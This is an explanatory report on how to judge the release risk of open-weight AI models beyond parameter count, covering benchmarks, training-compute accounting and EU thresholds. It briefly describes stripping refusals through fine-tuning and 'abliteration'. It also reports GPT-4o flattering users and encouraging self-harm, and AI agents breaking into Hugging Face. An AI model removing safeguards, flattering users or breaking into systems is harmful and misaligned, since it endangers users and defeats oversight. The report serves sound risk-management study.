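# Indicators of release risk for open-weight AI models other than parameter count

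## Why model size became a guide to open release

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and most of the leading Chinese models are released this way. Before each release, someone has to decide whether the model is safe to make public permanently, and for years that decision depended heavily on the model's size, measured by parameter count (the number of trained values). Developers and regulators tended to treat small models as harmless enough to publish and large ones as a reason for caution.

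Small models have since become so capable that parameter count is no longer much of a guide to release risk. People who make or check release decisions need other indicators, or measurable quantities that help them judge how risky a release would be. Risk here refers to the model's hazard, which is the serious harm that people could do with the released weights or modified versions of them.

### Weights, training and use

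A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, using billions of stored numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions. These numbers are called parameters or weights, and the two words mean the same thing in discussions of release.

A model's parameters start out with random values. During training, the developer feeds the model text split into short pieces called tokens. A training program compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. For a large language model, this continues for trillions of tokens, according to *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The long first stage, on a broad mass of text, is called pretraining. Once training ends, the values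 stay fixed, and every later use of the model is inference, which means running the calculation on a new input. The trained model is a set of files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it.

People can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, such as text in a language that the original data hardly covered. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use it to undo that training. Fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. Some changes need no new data. Quantization stores each parameter with less precision so that the model fits in less memory, pruning deletes parameters, and merging combines several models into one.

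Distillation passes ability from a strong model to another by training the second on the first's answers to a very large number of questions. Many firms do this with their own models. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, lists Google's Gemma, which descends from Gemini, and Anthropic's Haiku, which descends from Opus. Distillation is one way a small model can come to do things that once took a large one.

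Parameter count is also ambiguous for some models. In an ordinary network, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer holds 64 experts and the router picks four, only a sixteenth of that layer's expert parameters are used for that token. Such a model therefore has two sizes. The total count includes every parameter in the files and determines how much memory the model needs. The active count includes only the parameters used for a given token and largely determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Two models with the same total count can differ many times over in speed and running cost, so a description like "a 100-billion-parameter model" is of little use unless it's clear which count is meant.

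### What a release gives away

Most models that people loosely call open source are released without their training data or training code. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the term open-weight in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. But releasing the weights alone is enough to raise questions of risk.

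The release of an open-weight model is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because that model's weights were open and people were downloading it more than three million times a month. Downloaded copies remain even if a hosting site deletes its page. The French company Mistral AI once published a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Developers can publish a corrected version of a flawed model, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

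The developer also can't see what people do with the model once its weights are released. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests and answers with separate filters, keep logs and close accounts. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reported that Anthropic had found people using its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and had banned and reported the accounts. The maker of an open-weight model would probably never have learned of such use. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models with clever prompts, and sometimes through the fine-tuning services that companies sell, but a company that hosts its model can notice this and respond.

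Users can also modify a released model. Fine-tuning can remove its trained refusals, and so can "abliteration", a technique that suppresses refusals inside the model. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face when it searched for "abliterated". Most people who want such a model need no skill to get one because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the result. Anyone judging a release therefore has to consider every version others could make from the weights, as well as the developer's own.

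People want open weights because of these same freedoms. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study its inner workings directly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators needed an AI model to analyse the attack. Safeguards on the closed models blocked the work, so they used GLM, an open-weight model. Withholding a model also has drawbacks, and a crude indicator does damage when it holds back harmless models.

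### The choices open to a developer

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) divides access to generative AI systems into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Five choices matter most for a decision about weights.

| Choice | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The weights, for anyone | Very little; licence terms are hard to enforce |
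| Staged release | More access step by step, often ending with the weights | Test, watch for misuse and stop, until the weights go out |
| Gated access | The weights or a service, for approved people only | Choose who gets in, though not what they pass on |
| Hosted access only | Answers, through a website or a programming interface | Filter, log, limit and withdraw access |
| No release | Nothing, or a description | Everything |

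A developer can combine staging and gating, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, which went to vetted security partners first and became downloadable last. Both methods can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after twelve days. Gated weights can also spread, since an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague and the developer cannot tell. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier.

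Cautious choices are valuable because a firm can release a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released.

### Why size looked like a sensible guide

The clearest early example of using model size to guide release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published the version with 124 million parameters at once, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI staged the release by size because performance "tends to improve with model size". The company planned to learn from each release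 before publishing a bigger version. By the final release, it had found little evidence of misuse.

Size was a fair guide in that case because the four versions came from one developer at one time and differed mainly in size. Even so, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, who studied how people respond to machine-written text, saw diminishing returns from the larger versions. Parameter count is much worse at ranking models from different firms and different years.

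Hardware was a second reason to use model size as a guide, though it also supports the opposite conclusion. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, the largest GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold, while Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 5.6 terabytes. Few organisations can train a model that large, so a high parameter count identified a handful of developers whom a regulator might want to watch. But few people can run one, either. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the very largest open models is mostly a concern with well-resourced actors, and NTIA noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown demand can be served. On these grounds alone, a large model would be safer to publish than a small one. The usual rule treated large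 models as riskier because people assumed that their extra ability outweighed the smaller number of people who could use them, and that small models had too little ability for wide access to matter.

Commercial interest favoured the same rule. The biggest model was normally the product that a firm most wanted to sell and least wanted to give to competitors. Among releases from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly near the open end of the range, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to stay closed. She said that safety might explain part of this, but also pointed to the number of large companies now able to build such models and keep them to themselves. The pattern has continued. According to RedMonk, Meta kept its Muse Spark closed in 2026 and then promised to release the weights of Muse Glimmer, a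 smaller model that it had distilled from Spark. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under a standard open-source licence and a 2.4-trillion version under a commercially restrictive one. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Companies tended to release the weights of small models and keep large models on their own servers. Outsiders could easily mistake this pattern for a safety norm and infer that the companies had judged small models safe and large ones dangerous. Sometimes they had, but the pattern also had a commercial cause. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights of K3 shows how much the pattern depends on a firm's strategy.

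Finally, parameter count was convenient because it is a single number that developers liked to advertise and anyone with the weights can calculate. Outsiders could sometimes work it out even for a closed model. Researchers used a testing tool from the open research group EleutherAI to determine the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's programming interface. Counting parameters requires no laboratory, expert panel or secret test set, and two people who check the same weights will get the same answer.

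That made model size attractive to people who write rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition, reproduced in NTIA's *Glossary*, requires "at least tens of billions of parameters". A smaller model fell outside the definition however dangerous it was, and a larger model met it only if it had a hazardous ability or could easily be modified to have one. NTIA took the minimum to be ten billion parameters and conceded in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that many highly capable open models fell below it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

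The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives parameter count a softer role, as one factor among several. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact match those of models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for its most demanding category. *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, lists the number of parameters first, ahead of training data and training compute. A separate passage, quoted in the European Commission's guidance, treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. That passage concerns how many kinds of task a model can do, not how much harm it could help someone cause.

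### The candidates to replace it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. A capability assessment tests what the model can do in a risky domain such as biology or cyber attack. Because anyone can alter released weights, evaluators can also measure capability after modification by fine-tuning the model for harm and then testing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that worst-case assessment requires this step. Comparing the result with what people can already do with existing models and tools gives the marginal risk, which is the danger that the release itself adds. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a model's safeguards, or to restore an ability it lacks, by changing its weights. Inference cost per task is the expected cost of running the model until it completes a given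 task. The last possible indicator is the content of the training data, particularly whether the developer removed hazardous material before pretraining.

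## Three tests for any indicator of release risk

The candidate indicators are as different as a count of arithmetic operations, a score on a biology test and a price in dollars. Three tests make them comparable. They are whether people can measure the indicator, how easily a developer can game it (change its value without changing the hazard), and how well it separates hazardous models from harmless ones. Parameter count lasted as a guide largely because it is so easy to measure, and measurability is the easiest of the three qualities to notice.

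### Measurability

A tester first needs a written definition of the indicator, because two people can't check each other's figures until they agree on what to count. The tester then needs to know who can measure it, at what stage of the model's life, and with how much error.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses "determination time" for the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the compute. It can get test results only once it has a model to test, and can count users only once people are using the model. An indicator that can be measured only after the weights are public comes too late to affect the decision to release them.

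It also matters whether outsiders can check an indicator, because developers have an interest in the result. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a capability test. Checking a figure for training compute may require monitoring the machines, and the size of the training data may be impossible to observe from outside. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an earlier New York policy on AI that left companies alone to decide whether it covered them, and many show no sign of complying.

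An error in an estimate matters only if it could put the model on the wrong side of the threshold, the value at which a duty, a further test or a refusal to release applies. If an estimate of 60 billion parameters is accurate to within a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 180 billion, so the estimate can't show whether the model is above a 100-billion threshold. The same accuracy would be enough for a model estimated at two billion parameters.

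### Resistance to gaming

To test for gaming, an evaluator can list the easiest ways for a developer whose model is just above a threshold to get it just below, estimate how much money, time and model quality each would take, and check whether each also reduces the hazard. If the only easy way to lower the number is to remove the dangerous ability, the indicator is a good one, because gaming it makes the model safer. If a developer can lower the number in an afternoon and leave the ability intact, the threshold will stop only developers who don't try to get around it.

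Some changes that lower an indicator's value are ordinary engineering that firms do anyway to save money. These are the hardest to guard against, because they cost the developer nothing extra and nobody can prove the developer made them to lower the value.

### Predictive power

Testing an indicator's predictive power requires a set of models already assessed for hazard by a more careful method. The tester applies the indicator's threshold to each model and counts the false negatives (hazardous models classified as safe) and false positives (harmless models classified as hazardous).

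Take an invented example of 200 models, of which careful examination has shown 10 to be hazardous.

| | Hazardous models (10) | Harmless models (190) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 38 (false positives) |
| Below the threshold | 2 (false negatives) | 152 |

The indicator misses 20% of the hazardous models and stops 20% of the harmless ones. Because harmless models are much more common, only 8 of the 46 models it stops (about 17%) are hazardous. A lower threshold would miss fewer hazardous models but stop more harmless ones. Models change quickly, so the counts apply only to the date and set of models they came from.

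With real models, the main difficulty is knowing which ones are hazardous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no evidence of safety, and that without tracking, people may not realise a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until after its release. In practice, testers use a stand-in for hazard, usually a capability test, so any miss rate they report is only as reliable as the stand-in.

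### Why a missed hazard weighs more with open weights

A developer or regulator who sets a threshold is choosing how many misses to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Let p be the probability that a model is hazardous given the indicator's value, M the loss from publishing a hazardous model, and H the loss from holding back a harmless one. The expected loss is p × M from publishing and (1 − p) × H from holding back, so holding back is better whenever p is greater than H / (H + M). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 2% if a miss is fifty times as bad.

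Irreversibility raises M, since open weights come with what *Beyond the Binary* calls "no undo button". Damage can also spread beyond the released model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Tse and colleagues add that when many applications depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the products built on it.

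H stays fairly low because developers can publish later. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set capability thresholds for action more conservatively for open models than for closed ones, whose built-in safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes that irreversibility makes every step before release more important.

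This reasoning has a limit, because no test brings p down to zero, and someone who treated M as infinite would never publish anything. H is not zero either, as Hugging Face's investigators found when they could get help only from an open model. Whoever sets a threshold has to choose a ratio of M to H and be able to defend it.

### First filters and deciding tests

More false alarms are acceptable from an indicator that only selects models for closer examination than from one used to decide whether the developer may release the weights.

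Suppose someone lowers the threshold in the invented example until it selects all 10 hazardous models and 95 of the 190 harmless ones. The test would then be useful as a first filter, because examiners would look closely at 105 models instead of 200 and clear the harmless ones, whose developers would lose only some time. It would be a bad way to make the final decision, because it would block half of all harmless releases.

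The careful test can't correct the filter's misses, because it is never applied to models the filter leaves out. If a filter selects 90% of hazardous models and the next test recognises 95% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. Even a perfect second test couldn't raise the total above 90%. A filter should therefore be cheap, available early and biased towards selecting too many models. A deciding test can be slow and expensive, but it needs low rates of both misses and false alarms, because a developer whose release it blocks will want to know why.

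### Four kinds of threshold and the EU's list

The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, compares four kinds of threshold that a law could use to decide which developers it covers.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the value exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time | Misses small firms with powerful models and catches big firms that are only trying AI out |
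| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Leaves out how people distribute and use the model |
| The model itself | Score on finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Experts don't agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After deployment | The developer may not know it, especially if the model is open |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups could exempt firms with few staff, but one who wants to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities would do better to sort models by their results on tests of those abilities. They advise against general measures of company size, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are modest firms by headcount, and DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model. They also advise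 against using training compute alone, but accept it as an "initial filter". They want lawmakers to be able to replace any measure they choose, as well as adjust its value.

For open-weight release, the table's impact thresholds fail outright, because users can be counted only after the weights are out, when there is no release decision left to make. Parameter count falls between the cost and model categories, because the developer sets it before training, like a budget, and anyone can read it off the finished model files.

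The EU's AI Act mixes several kinds. Its default criterion for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but Annex XIII lets the Commission look at other things too. As Bommasani and colleagues summarise it, the list includes:

- the number of parameters
- the size of the dataset
- the estimated cost or time of training
- the estimated energy consumption
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities
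- its reach in the EU market, through at least 10,000 registered business users or the number of registered end users

A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria. Considering this range of evidence guards against relying on one bad indicator, but it makes decisions less predictable, since a developer can't know in advance how the Commission will weigh seven billion parameters against a high test score. The criteria on reach also suit hosted services better than open weights. People can download an open model and run it at home without registering, so a widely used one could have few registered users.

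### Parameter count as a measurement

*Beyond the Binary* reports that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators on Hugging Face, some are about 400 times larger than others, and takes this as a sign that their capabilities and risks differ substantially. Size supports that inference only if it passes the three tests.

Once a model's weights are released, few indicators are easier to measure than parameter count. The one serious difficulty is choosing between total and active parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, the total count accounts for 67% of the variation in how many facts a model knows, and the active count for only 41%.

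Before a model's weights are released, outsiders usually have to estimate its parameter count, because developers of closed models almost always keep it secret. Li estimated it by asking models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. The 90% range ran from about a third of each estimate to three times it. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models continue sentences from famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which larger models have memorised more thoroughly. The method gave correct lower bounds for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested. A lower bound can show that a model is above a threshold but not that it is below one. Nikolić also assumes that the developer isn't trying to disguise how much the model has memorised.

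Parameter count is easy to game. A developer can't fake the number of published weights, but can use pruning or distillation to shrink a model while keeping much of its ability. Firms already use both methods to cut costs.

A model's ability can also rise while its parameter count stays the same. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 expert-written questions about language and literature. DeepSeek's V3 earned 2.7% of the available marks as a base model and 40.5% after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base model was tested with different prompts and output limits, so training may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a threshold on parameter count would treat the two versions the same.

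### How well parameter count predicts ability

The broadest evidence comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), which collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, ranging from instruction-following to mathematics and science. For each date, Puri took the models that had reached a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, this size dropped about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. The individual benchmarks showed similar trends.

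A tenfold drop in a year means that the required size halves about every three and a half months. This agrees well with the "Densing Law", an earlier estimate cited by Li that ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If a dangerous ability followed the same curve, a size threshold that was right when a regulator set it would be ten times too high a year later. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned models to do well on such benchmarks.

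At any one date, larger models still tend to score higher. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from professional certificates in network and industrial security, and found a strong positive link between size and accuracy among the open-weight ones. But Qwen3 14B scored close to Llama 3.1 405B, which is 29 times its size, and Llama 2 70B scored far below newer models of about the same size.

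*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested models on 321 questions from Japanese financial exams held in 2026 and compared the scores of nine open-weight models with their total parameter counts. The correlation was r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for, here 67%, which leaves about a third to other causes. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.96, by the usual approximation.

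A release decision concerns a single model, so exceptions to the correlation matter more than the average. A size threshold lets through small models that are unusually capable for their size. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 73.1%, higher than three trillion-parameter models about twice its size. Models of the same size can also differ, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 both have 2.8 trillion parameters but scored 83.4% and 79.9%. These are the only three of the nine models that scored above 70%. A regulator who tried to identify them with a threshold just under a trillion parameters would select the two Kimi models and miss DeepSeek's, a false negative rate of one in three. The threshold would also select at least three models that scored below 63%.

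Foster and colleagues found even less of a link. Among their 14 open-weight models, which ranged from about 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, no correlation between size and the quality of answers was statistically significant. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 51.1%, slightly ahead of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 at 49.1%. Size did appear to matter when they added three closed models, but only because of their estimates of those models' sizes. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate link.

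Li's results help explain why the studies disagree. Across 93 open-weight models, the share of Li's factual questions answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that better training methods let a model learn to reason with fewer parameters, but that it still has to store each fact somewhere. This fits the Japanese exams, where missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure, and the literary questions, where performance depended heavily on later training.

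None of these studies measured harm or sorted models into hazardous and harmless. They scored models on general benchmarks, security certificates, Japanese finance, literary analysis and obscure facts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives a reason to expect some connection between such scores and harm, since the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make models valuable also seem to make them dangerous. But we still don't know how many hazardous models a given size threshold would miss.

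Parameter count can still support the one narrow claim that a very small model can't hold much detailed factual knowledge, no matter when it was trained. This limit offers less protection than it seems to, because a model can look up what it doesn't know. When Sugiura and colleagues gave their models a terminal and web access, GLM 5.3 Flash rose from 57.7% to 87.6%, and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 finished last of the twelve models they tested.

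## Counting the compute used to train a model

Training compute measures how much computation went into setting a model's parameters, which parameter count does not. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) estimated that an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, while another with only 600 million took about 1.3 × 10²³. The smaller model took more compute because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, against 3.3 trillion for the larger one.

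Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable first filter. It is easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out computing hardware could check it without seeing anything proprietary. But they note that there is no standard way to measure it, so two people can give very different figures for the same model.

### Counting from the architecture

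Training on a token takes a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust each parameter. In the forward pass, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations. That makes roughly six operations per active parameter per token:

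C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it. In one of the Commission's examples, the developer went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The formula omits some of the computation a model does to relate each token to the others in a text. The omitted amount grows with the length of the text but is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would switch to the detailed calculation if developers began training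 mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

DeepSeek (2024) published both inputs for its V3 model, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. The company pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameter count would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for V3's pretraining, which is 18 times too high. That would put it at six times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, when the correct figure is a third of the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the short formula in the European Commission's guidelines uses the total count. The Commission offers that formula only for some dense models, in which every parameter processes every token. For other designs, the developer has to multiply the number of passes by the actual operations in each one. Erben and colleagues tell developers to count only active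 parameters.

### Counting from the hardware

In the other method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reached in practice. Utilisation is usually 20% to 60% in language model training, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

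DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s to train V3, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and the H100's peak speed is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It's about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. DeepSeek used a mixture of formats that included 8-bit, so both speeds are worth trying in the estimate.

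| Peak speed assumed | 20% utilisation | 50% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 8-bit, 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Estimates based on the same chip-hours differ sixfold, and the highest is above the EU threshold. The architecture count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations helps narrow the range. To perform that many operations during the pretraining hours, the chips must have run at about 34% of their 16-bit peak or 17% of their 8-bit peak. The low and middle estimates are more believable than the high ones because 34% is well within the usual range and 17% is just below it.

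Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For V3, with 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, that is √(3.3 × 5.0) × 10²⁴, or about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but the result for V3 is nearly the same, at 4.0 × 10²⁴.

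The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate training compute, provided they record their assumptions and the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Assuming 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its own examples, gives an estimate for DeepSeek-V3 about 50% higher than the count based on its architecture. Developers therefore need to measure utilisation to stay within the margin.

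The hardware method counts all the computation that ran on the chips. For V3 this includes the stages after pretraining, which took about 4% of the chip hours. With the architecture method, the developer has to add each stage separately. But the hardware method can't separate two activities that shared the same chips, and it misses computation done on someone else's machines, such as generating answers bought from another company's model.

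### What belongs in the total

The bigger disagreements are about which compute to count. The European Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, but it will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, which counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their study helped inform the Commission's guidelines, though the Commission did not follow it on every point. The Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025, three months after the guidelines.

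| What used the compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the model | Count | Count |
| The model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if others could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
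| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Leave out | Leave out |
| Existing weights built into the model | Count the compute that trained them | Count a shared base once; for a mixture built from several models, count the largest |

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than adjusting the parameters. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

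Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They point out that the known statistical links between compute and performance concern pretraining, that later stages usually add only about 1% to the total, and that many outside developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The argument that later stages add little has weakened since 2024. The largest share that Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for its reasoning model R1.

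Even a complete count of training compute can understate how much a small amount of later training improves a model. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. They would still let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about a particular technique.

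**Synthetic data.** Developers often train on text written by another model or an earlier version of the same model. The European Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the data is private, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose the generating model has the same number of active parameters as the new one, and all the samples are equally long. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token because it needs only forward passes, while training takes six. Generating the 100 samples therefore takes 200 units of compute and training on 10 of them takes 60, so the total is more than four times the compute for training alone.

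Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable data, because other developers could also train on that data and it's often impossible to tell which model wrote which parts of a dataset. They concede that a recital in the AI Act (an explanatory passage in its preamble) lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

Both sets of rules leave out the compute used to train the teacher in distillation, which has a large effect on the totals for small open-weight models. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are private answers from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters, and generating them takes another 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The model's official total is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the developer published the answers,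 the compute used to generate them would also be left out.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a 2025 post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reads the guidelines differently, stating that the compute of the original model counts for distilled and quantized versions. The annex to the guidelines, which deserves more weight than the post's summary, lists the training of parent models among the things developers need not include. A developer close to the threshold would still do well to ask the Commission.

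**Discarded runs.** DeepSeek's published total excludes its earlier research and its experiments on architecture and data. This is consistent with the rules of the European Commission and of Erben and colleagues, who reason that researchers learn from a failed experiment but that it contributes nothing directly to the final parameters. The exclusion makes totals easier to compare between companies, but the totals understate the compute used to develop a capable model.

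When a company downloads and fine-tunes a model that another developer trained, the European Commission wants the total to include the compute used to train the original model. A company that used 10²² FLOP to fine-tune V3 would therefore have a total of at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3's compute would not count toward the total for a new model trained on V3's answers, although that model would also owe much of its ability to V3.

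Training compute is harder to count when someone combines several models. Erben and colleagues discuss ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, joined into a mixture of experts. The total is 10²⁶ FLOP, but the combined model isn't ten times as capable, so Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single figure, here 10²⁵ FLOP. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

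### Effective compute

A developer in 2026 gets more out of each operation than a developer in 2023 did, because architectures, data and training methods have improved. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for these improvements. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a model trained with C FLOP t years after a reference year has an effective compute of

E = C × gᵗ

This is roughly the compute a developer would have needed in the reference year to get the same performance.

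The result depends heavily on g, and published estimates of it vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at about 3. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave a central estimate of 6 and a range of 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated 16 to 60 for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know that the result is possible and can often train on the earlier model's answers.

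A hypothetical model trained in 2026 with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as V3's pretraining, illustrates the consequences when its compute is expressed in 2023 terms.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Gain over three years | Effective compute in 2023 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Epoch AI, low end | 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 27 | 8.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | Epoch AI, central figure | 216 | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |
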